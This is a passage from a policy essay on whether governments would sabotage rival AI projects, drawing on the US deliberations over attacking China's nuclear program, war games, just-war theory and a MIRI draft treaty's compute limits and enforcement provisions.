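| July 1963 | Kennedy's envoy in Moscow tries to interest the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in action against the program | Khrushchev refuses to discuss it and plays down the danger |
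| September 1963 | Taiwan's security chief, Chiang Ching-kuo, proposes a commando raid | Kennedy doubts that it would work, and officials agree to study it |
| December 1963 | The Joint Chiefs finish a plan for conventional bombing | It needs a large number of flights, and nobody orders it |
| September 1964 | Bundy sounds out the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin | Dobrynin treats a Chinese bomb as inevitable |

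Chiang was in a similar position to an AI company advising a government about a rival. Taiwan knew a lot about mainland China and had a great deal to gain from an attack, since a Chinese bomb would probably end its government's hopes of retaking the mainland. Chiang assured Kennedy that CIA officials considered the raid feasible. Kennedy asked whether China wouldn't shoot down the planes carrying the 300 to 500 men, and said he didn't want another Bay of Pigs, the failed landing in Cuba in 1961. He was right to be suspicious, but Taiwan's intelligence services believed that Lanzhou was already active in 1963, which was closer to the truth than Washington's own estimate. American officials seem to have ignored them. Interested advisers can be right, so officials need to check their claims instead of only discounting them.

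The most careful analysis came from Robert Johnson, a State Department planner. In October 1963 he argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power in Asia. He reasoned that China's leaders would remain cautious because American forces could destroy China, while China could not reach the United States. Kennedy probably never saw the study, and he died before Robert Johnson finished a second one, on the merits of an attack, in April 1964.

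The April study found real advantages to an attack, such as giving India less reason to build its own bomb. But the United States might not have found all the important plants, and destroying the known ones might delay China by only four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground, and it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Robert Johnson thought a covert raid was the most politically feasible form of attack if the United States could hide its role, but he preferred to save even that for a response to open Chinese aggression.

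He thought a team of saboteurs from Taiwan might be able to destroy Baotou, the plant that analysts had mistaken for a plutonium reactor. He described Lanzhou, which had made its first bomb-grade uranium that January, as "possibly incompleteable". A raid on Baotou alone in the spring of 1964 would therefore have risked war with China and probably would not have prevented the test.

Bundy was still drawn to an attack and thought a summary of Robert Johnson's views played down the problem too much. On September 15, 1964, he met the secretaries of state and defense and the head of the CIA, and they decided that letting China test was better than "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". Lyndon Johnson, now president, agreed the same day. These five men could decide without informing Congress, which didn't require presidents to report covert action until 1974.

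Several things discouraged them from acting. Moscow would not help, and without its support, China was more likely to retaliate and other countries to object. Lyndon Johnson wanted to avoid a war with China while the conflict in Vietnam grew. He was also campaigning as the candidate of peace in an election seven weeks away, although Burr and Richelson can't tell how much that mattered. When Richard Helms, a senior CIA official, brought up attacking the nuclear plants, White House staff told him to keep his mouth shut.

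After the test, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and it did not attack its neighbors in the way Kennedy had feared. Robert Johnson and the analysts who expected China to stay cautious had been right about the most important question, though wrong about the plants. In 1988 Bundy dismissed the episode as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". Documents released later showed that the planning had been serious and that he had been at the center of it.

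### How much leaders' beliefs explain

The political scientist Rachel Whitlark thinks the difference between Kennedy and Johnson is typical. In *All Options on the Table* (2021), she argues that leaders' beliefs are a better explanation of when governments choose preventive force than institutions or the balance of power. Volpe (2018), in *Article Review 91*, describes in detail the argument as Whitlark made it in an earlier article.

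In Whitlark's theory, leaders take office with a general view of whether the spread of nuclear weapons makes war more likely. They also judge whether a particular adversary could be deterred once it had the bomb. Leaders who are optimistic about both won't ask for military options. Kennedy was a pessimist. He had long worried about accidental nuclear war and about one country's bomb leading others to build their own, and he doubted that a nuclear-armed Mao Zedong could be deterred. Whitlark describes Johnson as a "weak optimist" who trusted nuclear deterrence and felt less threatened.

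The Chinese case is a good test because both presidents faced the same program and had the same national security adviser, CIA director and secretaries of state and defense. Neither president doubted that China was trying to build a bomb. In the earlier threshold formula's terms, they agreed roughly on p, the probability that the danger was real, but disagreed about H, the harm that an attack would avert, and better photographs of Lanzhou could not have settled that disagreement.

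Some circumstances did change, though. By the time Johnson decided, Moscow had repeatedly turned down American approaches, the White House had a study of the costs of attacking that was completed after Kennedy's death, and China's nuclear test was only a month away. Volpe suggests that Johnson may have reviewed Kennedy's options and found it was too late to use them. Johnson also didn't need to order feasibility studies, because Kennedy had already ordered them. After the test, Johnson appointed a committee on nuclear proliferation that did examine the use of force, although Whitlark doesn't count this because its members were outside advisers.

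The decision of September 15 also fits Whitlark's theory poorly. Johnson agreed to explore joint preventive action with the Soviet Union and left open an attack if war broke out with China, so he had at least considered force. And Kennedy, the pessimist, never ordered an attack. The theory explains well why Kennedy's officials produced so many plans, but it explains less well why neither president used them. The practical obstacles seem to explain that at least as well.

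Volpe adds a case that is hard to explain by officials' beliefs about nuclear proliferation. Under George H. W. Bush, senior officials wanted to keep force "off the table" with North Korea, even though Dick Cheney and Paul Wolfowitz, both famously pessimistic about proliferation, served in the administration. Optimism about proliferation has also been uncommon among American officials, so it can't be the main reason preventive attacks are rare.

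Even the more modest version of Whitlark's argument is a problem for sabotage-based deterrence. A president sure that the world could not live with a Chinese superintelligence would probably ask for options against a laboratory that another president would regard as an ordinary competitor. China can't learn the American threshold from published doctrine alone if it changes with each election. But Robert Johnson's studies are a reason not to treat leaders' beliefs as fixed. Secretary of State Dean Rusk liked the 1963 study and sent the president a summary of Johnson's work. One of Bundy's staff concluded from it that the United States had less reason to attack.

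### Evidence from tabletop exercises

Since no public record shows a leader deciding whether to sabotage an AI project, researchers have looked at how people behave in games. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes one called Intelligence Rising, in which typically four teams play governments, such as China and the United States, and the main technology companies. The game's developers reported that governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the front-runner from deploying "radically transformative AI". The developers said they had become more worried about this over time. The teams playing companies often emphasized safety when talking to governments but gave it a low priority internally. Attacks on chip supplies and other disruptions slowed AI development without stopping it, and made relations less stable.

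These results make it plausible that a losing government would turn to force, as MAIM predicts, but "sometimes" gives no frequency. The findings are the impressions of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years, not results from a controlled experiment. The developers built the game around a race and intended it partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so it isn't surprising that the players raced and got into danger.

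More importantly, players don't have to answer the question that real officials would find hardest. They know transformative AI is possible because that is the game's premise, whereas a president would have to decide whether to believe an intelligence report. Players also don't face voters or risk losing cities if the other side retaliates.

War games about more familiar crises suggest greater caution. The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider reviewed games held at the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016 and found that players were reluctant to launch cyberattacks before a shooting war began, partly because they feared escalation. Those games didn't involve superintelligence, and higher stakes might have made the players bolder. But Kennedy's and Johnson's officials also believed the stakes were high, and they spent more than a year and a half discussing attacks that neither president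 ordered.

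## Whether a safety motive can be told apart from a bid for dominance

Kennedy's officials feared what China might do with a nuclear bomb, and they also wanted the United States to remain the strongest power in Asia. Both reasons favored attacking the same plants, so we can't tell from the plans alone which mattered more. Similarly, a government that sabotaged a rival's AI project might truthfully say the project was dangerous, but it would also have set back a competitor.

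### One conclusion from two dangers

MAIM's supporters count a rival's superintelligence as a threat whether or not its builders can control it, so nothing about a rival's project, including careful engineering, can show that it isn't a threat. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a short statement of the argument, concludes that states may sabotage "competing AI projects" to secure their survival. The word "competing" covers any project that rivals the saboteur's own, even a perfectly safe one.

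Losing control of an AI system would endanger everyone, while a system that stays under control strengthens the state that has it and threatens those that don't. How a government treats an identical project at home therefore shows how much weight it gives to each danger.

Let q again be the chance that the builders lose control, L a government's loss if they do, and D its loss if a rival keeps control and dominates. Add G, the government's gain if its own developers succeed and keep control. If a project does produce superintelligence, the government can expect these losses:

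from a rival's project: q × L + (1 − q) × D

from its own project: q × L − (1 − q) × G

Suppose L is 100, D is 80, G is 20 and q is 10 percent. The rival's project then carries an expected loss of 10 + 72 = 82, while the domestic one carries 10 − 18 = −8, a net gain. The government therefore wants to stop the rival's project and finish its own, although the two are equally likely to escape control. Only 10 of the 82 units of expected loss come from loss of control, the danger that threatens everybody.

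A double standard doesn't by itself prove that a government is lying about safety. But if q, the chance of losing control, rises to 30 percent, the figures become 86 and 16, and the government should stop both projects. If a government believed the risk was that high and still continued its own project, its decision would need another explanation. It might think its own engineers are much safer than the rival's, or it might value its own success at more than 43, over twice the figure in the example.

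Researchers also disagree about how large D is. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, points out that cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had every reason to use all its cyber capabilities. It adds that an AGI would have no reliable way into computers that aren't connected to other networks. Isolation can fail, as it did when the Stuxnet software reached Iran's centrifuges, probably on USB drives. But Stuxnet damaged equipment at one plant, which is far less than leaving a country defenseless.

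If those doubts are right, a rival's success would be unwelcome but bearable, and sabotage in the name of survival would look more like ordinary competition. If they are wrong, and whoever comes second will be dominated, then protecting oneself is nearly the same as seeking dominance, because a government could escape domination only by coming first or by making sure that nobody does.

### Coercion or self-defense

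Soon after Hendrycks and colleagues proposed MAIM, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) objected in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that the threat of sabotage was "unilateral and coercive". They meant that one state makes the threat on its own authority and uses the prospect of harm to change what another state does. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They regard the bid for total dominance as the aggression, and say the state threatening sabotage is trying "to maintain some balance of power".

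A threat can be coercive and still be justified, as when a police officer threatens to arrest a burglar. The objection that sabotage is unilateral is harder to answer, because the officer has to account for the arrest in court and the saboteur faces no such review.

The appeal to the balance of power also justifies sabotage by a trailing state more easily than sabotage by the leader, because slowing the leader narrows the gap while slowing a trailing state widens it. It would therefore cover a Chinese attack on an American laboratory more easily than an American attack on a Chinese one. A leader could use this defense only if it expected to lose its lead suddenly. Hendrycks and Khoja think this could happen, because an intelligence recursion could carry a country far ahead of rivals that are now within months of it.

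Their reply also depends on the builder's motive, because they use "aggression" to mean the pursuit of total dominance. Yet they tell states not to trust a builder's promise of peaceful use. The builder could answer that the saboteur's claim to want only a balance is no more trustworthy.

Rehman and colleagues also objected that a state that halts its program under threat loses about as much as one that refuses and suffers the sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states should tie their threats to especially risky methods, such as a recursion, which would push rivals toward safer ones. This is a good answer, because a state threatened only over one dangerous method can still compete using others. Fear of an accident can't easily explain a threat against any attempt to catch up, which would leave the target no way to compete.

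### A democratic lead as a safety measure

Some people think that dominance by the right states would make the world safe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the best-known version of this argument in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He proposed an "entente" of democracies that would develop powerful AI quickly, secure its supply chain and keep advanced chips from adversaries. The entente would use AI to gain military superiority and would share AI's benefits with countries that supported its strategy, until even its adversaries were better off accepting the bargain than competing. Amodei proposed withholding chips, not sabotaging laboratories, but a government determined to keep its lead could use the same reasoning to justify either.

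*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) shows how close a safety policy is to a bid for dominance. On their account, a state racing to AGI has two priorities, which are to avoid anything that would slow its own developers and to slow everyone else's. They distinguish the self-interested case for racing from a moral case, which holds that the world would be much better off if a democracy won, because a democracy is less likely to abuse its power.

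The moral case has strengths. Elections, courts and newspapers can restrain a democratic government, while China's leaders face much weaker checks. Waiting for an agreement with Beijing may also be futile. In *Promethean Rivalry*, Drexel sees "limited prospects for substantive cooperation" between the superpowers on the military uses of AI. And a comfortable lead would let developers slow down when something went wrong, which companies in a close race feel they can't do.

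But a lead improves safety only if the leading state is willing to let it shrink. A state seven months ahead could devote six months to safety work and still finish first. If it treats any narrowing of the gap as an emergency, its engineers get no extra time for that work.

Elections also don't make an AI system easier to control. The physicist Max Tegmark called the entente a "delusion" in a reply to Amodei and argued that a race toward systems nobody can control is suicidal for whichever side wins. A democracy's checks protect its citizens better than they protect foreigners, who can't vote there. They may not protect even the citizens if a small group or one person uses AGI to take over the world, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count as a catastrophic risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may make sense against an opponent that is certain to race, but they consider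 such certainty implausible and argue that a state that races makes its opponent more likely to do so.

The entente is also hard to reconcile with the self-defense argument for MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Amodei's prediction that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". A Chinese official could read that as a bid for dominance, because the entente's success would leave China subordinate even if the coalition never attacked it. Even if Amodei is sincere about democracy, his sincerity gives Beijing no reason to accept that outcome.

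### Planning for China not to be first

On August 27, 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the report *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration. Stokes assumes that AGI, meaning AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks, exists or is imminent, and examines how it would affect the contest between the United States and China. He does not forecast when AGI will arrive.

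The press made the report sound like a call for war. In a Futurism story titled *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, Wilkins (2026) summed up Stokes's idea as "simply bomb their data centers to smithereens". Some readers objected that they couldn't find such a proposal in the report.

Stokes's list of recommendations is more restrained and doesn't mention bombing. It proposes an exercise in which officials would work out when and how they might block a Chinese AGI project, which is different from advising them to block one. It also calls for diplomatic channels with allies and with China, and for better ways to track progress toward AGI. But Stokes does discuss attacks elsewhere. Wilkins quotes a passage in which a "laggard state" might sabotage the leader's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack. The French story *Un ancien responsable de l'administration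 Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* quotes Stokes as calling military strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to end in war.

The motive behind this planning is mostly about relative power. Stokes describes five ways in which AGI could change the balance between the two countries:

- faster economic growth
- influence over the world's information
- new military capabilities
- misalignment or loss of control on a large scale
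- political effects that follow from the rest

Loss of control is only one of the five, and the proposed exercise covers only China. The recommendations don't address when the US government should stop an American company from developing AGI.

Stokes also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. A second copy in American hands would add to the danger of AGI escaping control, but it would mean that China was no longer the only country with AGI. That is a defensible aim, and it falls short of wanting to dominate China, but a government that acted on it couldn't honestly say its purpose was to protect everyone from unsafe AI.

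Stokes also argues that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance", because a state would still have to find uses for it that worked and were worth the cost. Stokes adds that AGI is not the guiding aim of China's AI community in the way it is in Silicon Valley. If both points are right, a Chinese AGI project is less likely than many Americans fear and would do less harm if it succeeded, which weakens the case for sabotaging one.

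*Sharper* (2026), a CNAS newsletter, describes a report on Chinese AI by Stokes's colleague Daniel Remler as a framework for measuring absolute risks and an argument against thinking in terms of a relative "AI race". An official could in principle apply the same measure to a model from any country, which makes it easier to judge similar cases the same way. But Remler applies it to Chinese systems, and one of the dangers that worry him is the Communist Party's use of them. An American model would not pose that danger, however capable it was.

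### Intention, motive and mixed reasons

Just-war theory, the tradition of thought about when war is permissible, addresses this problem by requiring right intention, which means using force for the just cause and not for some other gain. Thomas Aquinas listed this requirement in the thirteenth century, alongside proper authority and a just cause.

Philosophers distinguish an intention, which is what someone is trying to bring about, from a motive, which is their further reason for wanting it. Someone who pulls a drowning stranger from a river in the hope of a reward intends a rescue, but their motive is money. An intention usually leaves more evidence than a motive because it determines what someone does and when they stop, which for the rescuer is when the stranger is on the bank.

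Fernando Tesón used this distinction to defend the invasion of Iraq. In *Ending Tyranny in Iraq* (2005), he argued that the war could count as a humanitarian intervention because the United States intended to remove a tyrant, even if its motive was American security. Terry Nardin replied in *Humanitarian Imperialism* (2005) that humanitarian intervention traditionally means rescuing people from massacre or similar atrocities, and that overthrowing a government to remake its country is a much larger project.

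People can disagree about how to describe a single act of sabotage. A government that wrecks a Chinese training run might intend to stop one dangerous experiment, or it might intend to keep China behind. If it intends only to stop the experiment, it should leave the laboratory alone once the laboratory switches to a safer method. If it attacks again whenever the laboratory starts to catch up, stopping the experiment was not its only aim.

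Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), didn't expect pure motives from any state. India invaded East Pakistan in December 1971, after the Pakistani army's killings had driven millions of refugees across the border, but it also wanted to weaken Pakistan. Walzer accepted the war as a humanitarian intervention because India's various motives led it to do what the Bengalis wanted. The Indian army beat the Pakistanis, left within months and imposed no political control on Bangladesh.

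Walzer judged the American intervention against Spain in Cuba in 1898 differently, calling it benevolent imperialism. Spain's treatment of the Cubans was brutal, and Congress declared in advance that the United States had no intention of ruling the island. But American troops then occupied it until 1902, and Washington made Cuba accept an American right to intervene again.

A use of force can therefore be just even if its motives are mixed, and a UN panel on collective security took the same view in its "proper purpose" criterion. The United States was at fault in Cuba for how it used the position the war had given it, which Congress's sincere-sounding promise did not prevent. The Bengalis, however, could say what they wanted, whereas sabotage to prevent a loss of control would protect people all over the world, most of whom would never hear of it. The engineers who lost their work would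 probably deny that anyone had needed protection.

### Declaring an existential threat

A government that wants to sabotage a foreign laboratory usually has to persuade somebody that the danger is extraordinary. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde describe this process in *Security* (1998), the main work on securitization theory. A speaker, usually an official, declares that something threatens the survival of the nation, or of something else the audience values, and asks for emergency measures that normal politics would not allow. The issue becomes a matter of security only if the audience accepts this claim; otherwise the speaker has only made a failed bid for exceptional powers.

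According to the theory, a speaker who calls a threat existential gains permission to set aside the usual rules, whether or not the threat is real. An official who calls a Chinese laboratory a threat to American survival is describing the laboratory but also asking for powers that would otherwise need more justification.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes one successful bid. After the release of ChatGPT, three ideas became popular in American policy circles: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got it first would dominate for a long time. Many officials concluded that the United States had to do everything it could to stop China from getting AGI first, and they chose chips as the chokepoint. Sabotage would go much further, but officials could defend it with the same three ideas.

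*AI and Grand Strategy*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, rejects the claim. It holds that China's pursuit of AI dominance "is not an existential threat", because American nuclear weapons keep the United States secure and the coming decades will have several centers of power. It still calls for the United States to try to lead in AI, so a person can take the competition seriously without supporting emergency powers to win it.

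Hendrycks and Khoja predict that as security experts grasp what superintelligence could do, norms will become "more accepting of efforts to disrupt it", and governments will then have little difficulty justifying sabotage at home and abroad. They may be right, but an argument can persuade people and still be wrong, as the large majority of Americans who supported invading Iraq in March 2003 later learned.

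Foreign audiences are harder to persuade. Hu Xijin, a former chief editor of a Chinese state newspaper, responded to coverage of Stokes's report by threatening missile attacks on the American mainland if the United States struck Chinese data centers, according to the Taiwanese news story *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」！中共戰狼嗆：飛彈打美國本土* from SETN. Hu doesn't speak for the government, but the same argument that persuades Americans to grant emergency powers may persuade Chinese readers that their country needs to retaliate.

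Covert sabotage avoids most of these audiences. An American president could order it after telling only eight members of Congress. This is one reason to judge saboteurs by their actions as well as their arguments. The political scientist Rita Floyd takes a similar approach to declared emergencies. She asks whether the declaration benefits the thing supposedly in danger or the people who made it, and compares what those people said with what they did afterwards.

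### Conduct that would reveal the motive

Outsiders can't observe a government's motive, but they can look for situations where a government that wants safety would behave differently from one that wants dominance. The best evidence is conduct that would set back a government seeking dominance.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an observer thinks it 50 percent likely that a government sabotaged a rival's AI project mainly for safety. Suppose also that 80 percent of governments acting mainly for safety would pause their own comparable work, but only 10 percent of governments seeking dominance would. A pause then raises the observer's confidence to 89 percent, and a refusal to pause lowers it to 18 percent. A promise to share the benefits of AI is weaker evidence. If 90 percent of the safety-minded governments and 70 percent of the others would make that promise, hearing it raises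 the observer's confidence from 50 percent to only 56 percent.

If a government that sabotages a rival's AI project accepts the same limits on its own developers, and outsiders can confirm this, that is good evidence of a safety motive. A government afraid of losing control of AI has nearly the same reason to restrict its own developers as to stop a rival's. But a pause might be a sham, with the best models still running in private, or it might change little because the developers were already stuck. Refusing the limits doesn't prove a bid for dominance, since the government may honestly believe that its own laboratories are safer, or may fear a third country.

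**Would it stop an ally's equally unsafe project?** An ally's project would pose the same danger with much less rivalry, so a government's willingness to stop it is better evidence of a safety motive. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a recursion would justifiably alarm even the builder's allies, because they too would suffer if it escaped control. There is some precedent in nuclear policy, where the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s to give up secret weapons programs. It used diplomatic pressure because both depended on American protection. A government may therefore treat allies and rivals differently and still pass, as long as it insists that the work stop in both cases. Even a government that passes may want dominance, since a leading state can have selfish reasons to keep its allies dependent. And until an ally has such a project, officials can only say what they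 would do.

**Does the saboteur use the delay to pull ahead?** Suppose a leader is seven months ahead and sabotages a rival's project, delaying it by six months. If the leader carries on at its normal pace, it ends up 13 months ahead. To avoid gaining from the sabotage, it would have to pause for six months. Outsiders could look for new training runs and more capable models, but they would see many of the results only long afterwards. A leader that pulls ahead might still have acted for safety and kept what it gained, as India kept the benefit of a weaker Pakistan.

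**Does the saboteur disclose its evidence?** A government that shows other states why it thought a project dangerous lets them catch its mistakes. It may have good reasons not to publish everything, because the evidence could expose a spy or help another laboratory build the same system, but it could still show the evidence confidentially to a few governments with no stake in the race. Other states would learn more from this about the project than about the saboteur's motive, because a government that wanted dominance would also gladly publish proof that its rival's laboratory was dangerous.

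**Does it offer to share the benefits?** A government that shares control of advanced AI gives up much of what makes dominance attractive, while one that shares only the products, such as medicines, gives up less. In Amodei's entente, countries receive the benefits in return for supporting the coalition's strategy, so the offer increases the coalition's influence. Sharing the models themselves would be stronger evidence against a wish for dominance, but it could increase the risk of losing control, so a cautious government might refuse.

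### Three saboteurs compared

The same questions give different answers for a leader that keeps racing, a leader that pauses and a laggard that attacks the leader:

| Question | Leader sabotages and races on | Leader sabotages and pauses | Laggard sabotages the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same limits at home? | No | Yes, if others can confirm the pause | Often unclear, because it has no comparable project yet |
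| Would it stop an ally? | Doubtful, since it won't stop itself | More likely | Unclear until an ally gets as far |
| Uses the delay to pull ahead? | Yes | No, if the pause matches the delay | Unclear until it draws level |
| Discloses its evidence? | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Shares the benefits? | An offer is hard to believe | An offer is easier to believe | It has less to offer |

A leader that keeps racing looks most like a state seeking dominance. In the payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute to supporters of racing, a state does best when it races alone, less well when both states hold back, worse when both race, and worst when only its opponent races. If both are racing, a state that knocks its rival out through sabotage therefore gets its best outcome.

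That leader could reply, as believers in a democratic lead do, that its own victory is the safety measure. If it is sincere, the tests can't separate its safety motive from its bid for dominance, because it sees dominance as the way to safety. Other governments should then judge the policy by its effects, which would include one state's monopoly. RAND researchers think states are relatively more likely to fight to preserve such a monopoly than to prevent one.

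A leader that pauses gives up the chance to race alone and accepts that both sides will hold back. Pausing is the most convincing way for a leader to show a safety motive, but the pause has to last. In the earlier example, the leader is still seven months ahead when both sides start again, and if it resumes early, it gets the larger lead. A leader might also pause briefly just to see whether the victim retaliates.

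The laggard's motive is the hardest to identify, because it may fear an accident, fear domination or want time to overtake, and slowing the leader serves all three. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American think tank, argues that China is behind in advanced models and the hardware to run them, and so gains by slowing everyone else down while it speeds up. That is true, but it would be just as true of the United States in the situation Stokes imagines, where China is about to reach AGI first. Since any laggard would gain this way, the gain can't show which motive a particular laggard has.

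*China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, from the advocacy group America First Policy Institute, alleges that Chinese developers have avoided falling irrecoverably behind by stealing from and sabotaging American companies, with the support of China's security services. But a developer that depends on copying American models would lose its source if the American laboratories stopped, so it has a reason not to sabotage them, at least until it can manage alone.

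The size of the delay is some evidence of the saboteur's motive. A laggard seven months behind draws level by delaying the leader seven months, but a year's delay puts it five months ahead. Saboteurs can't control the damage that precisely, so the extra delay may be accidental. What the laggard does next is better evidence. Delaney describes MAIM's recommended path as one on which the United States and China advance slowly and safely together, with the threat of sabotage still in place. A laggard that wanted this would slow down once it drew level and accept limits on itself, while one that wanted to win would keep going. But the former leader would have to decide whether to retaliate before it could see which the laggard did.

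## Criteria stated in advance

Other countries would more readily believe a saboteur that had published its criteria before it had a particular laboratory in mind. Suppose a government announces that it will act against any project that trains a model above a certain size without outside inspectors, and that it will stop once inspectors arrive. Its own officials would find it harder to attack a smaller project, because allies and legislators could see them breaking the rule. Foreign developers would know how to avoid an attack. After an attack, third countries could check how large the model was, which is easier than judging whether the saboteur was sincerely afraid.

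A criterion may serve one of these purposes well and another badly. A developer knows how it supervises its AI systems, so a criterion about supervision gives it clear warning. But a foreign government can't easily check that supervision, so it may accuse the developer wrongly, and third countries couldn't tell who was right.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, from standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow, defines the difference by timing, with legislators deciding what a rule requires before anyone acts and courts deciding what a standard requires afterwards. Writing a good rule takes effort, which is worthwhile when the same situation arises often, as it does in traffic. When situations are rare and varied, it takes less effort to adopt a standard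 and let a court work out the details.

Kaplow's reasoning favors a standard over a precise rule for projects that might produce superintelligence, because they are rare and varied, but it assumes that a court will apply the standard. Without a court, the saboteur decides what the standard required, when it already knows which answer it wants. This is the main argument for precise rules here. It also explains why a deliberately vague line can deter a rival but can't justify an attack on it.

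People can evade precise rules by following only their exact wording, and the rules go out of date. Precise rules also don't settle disputes about facts. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning underground nuclear tests of more than 150 kilotons. During the 1980s, the US government said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit. Many American seismologists thought the government was overestimating Soviet explosions, because the rock under the main Soviet test site carries shock waves better than the rock in Nevada. Everyone accepted the limit and disagreed only about the measurements. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site, and the treaty came into force two years later.

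### A limit on computing power

The most detailed rules for AI projects are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by four MIRI researchers. One of them, David Abecassis, had written MIRI's critique of MAIM. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence, perhaps for decades. The researchers acknowledge that the political will for this doesn't exist yet.

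They cite the 1974 test limit as a precedent, arguing that numerical caps prevent disputes over the meaning of words. Their caps apply to the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model:

- Above 10²⁴, training is forbidden.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer must report the run beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it.
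- Below 10²², anyone may train without permission.
- For models that existed before the agreement, further training above 10²³ is forbidden.

Owners would also have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, they would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so cheating with a small hidden cluster would be slow.

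The draft also doesn't require anyone to judge a developer's intentions. Anyone who exceeds the limits without authorization is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, whatever they say they are doing. This presumption will sometimes be wrong, for instance if a company is training a very large medical model, so the draft allows exceptions for safe uses unless Washington or Beijing vetoes them.

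Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they use computing power as a proxy. The proxy gets worse as algorithms improve. They cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continues, a training run of C operations, t years after the limit is set, achieves what would originally have taken

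C × 3ᵗ operations

For a limit fixed at 10²⁴, this gives:

| Years since the limit was set | Originally needed to match a run at the limit | Limit that would be as strict as the original |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²² |
| 6 | 7.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 × 10²¹ |

After a little over four years, a run of 10²² operations, which needs no permission, would produce a model as capable as one that the original limit was meant to forbid. Scher and colleagues set that limit slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ operations that DeepSeek used for its V3 model. If the trend has held since August 2025, even by December 2026 the largest permitted run would be equivalent to one of about 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations in August 2025. That is more than DeepSeek used for V3 and about the same as it used for R1, the model that surprised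 officials in Washington.

A treaty could account for steady progress by cutting the limit to a third every year, but it couldn't schedule cuts for sudden advances. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the computing power needed by an estimated factor of 7.2. The MIRI draft therefore also bans research into better algorithms, which would slow progress if the ban worked. It also lets the head of a technical body change the limits at once when waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both accept it.

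These provisions help keep the rule up to date by restoring some discretion. Somebody has to decide whether a piece of mathematics counts as forbidden research, and an official who can lower the limit overnight can make a lawful project unlawful.

Choosing the original number also takes judgement. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, only four of which set a limit above which training is forbidden: 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and, in two cases, 10²⁷. At a threefold improvement per year, the thousandfold gap between the lowest and highest limits represents more than six years of progress. The lowest would not single out a dangerous project today, because between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it by the middle of 2025. A government using it as a trigger for sabotage could justify attacking almost any leading developer, American or Chinese.

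### What the draft allows against violators

Scher and colleagues are unusually open about the use of force. Their draft authorizes "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. A member state could act on "credible evidence" that anyone, inside or outside the agreement, was breaking the main limits or was about to. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, sanctions and other peaceful measures would have to come first.

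A state that acts would have to publish a statement, as soon as security permits, giving the target, the purpose and the conditions for stopping. It couldn't use the action to change a government or take territory. Other members would promise not to retaliate against an action that met the requirements. An executive council, initially the United States and China, would review each action afterwards.

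A state can learn much more from these criteria than from the MAIM proposal about when its rivals will attack it and when they will stop. Scher and colleagues argue that a treaty could leave the criteria unstated, but that stating them strengthens deterrence and makes abuse easier to prevent. They are probably right about abuse, because a saboteur that has published its conditions for stopping will find it awkward to continue once the victim has met them.

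The precise limits mostly apply to the target's conduct, though, while a state responding to a violation has to meet vaguer standards such as "credible", "necessary" and "proportionate". The council also acts by consensus, so a finding that American sabotage was unjustified would apparently need American agreement. Countries that never joined would face the same actions as members. A member could withdraw only with a year's notice, during which it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and other states could still act against it afterwards. Most countries would therefore be subject to criteria that two powerful states had written and could revise without them.

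### Red lines for capabilities

Limits on what AI can do, or on what people may do with it, address the danger more directly than limits on computing power. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, urges governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. Dan Hendrycks, the MAIM proposal's lead author, also signed it.

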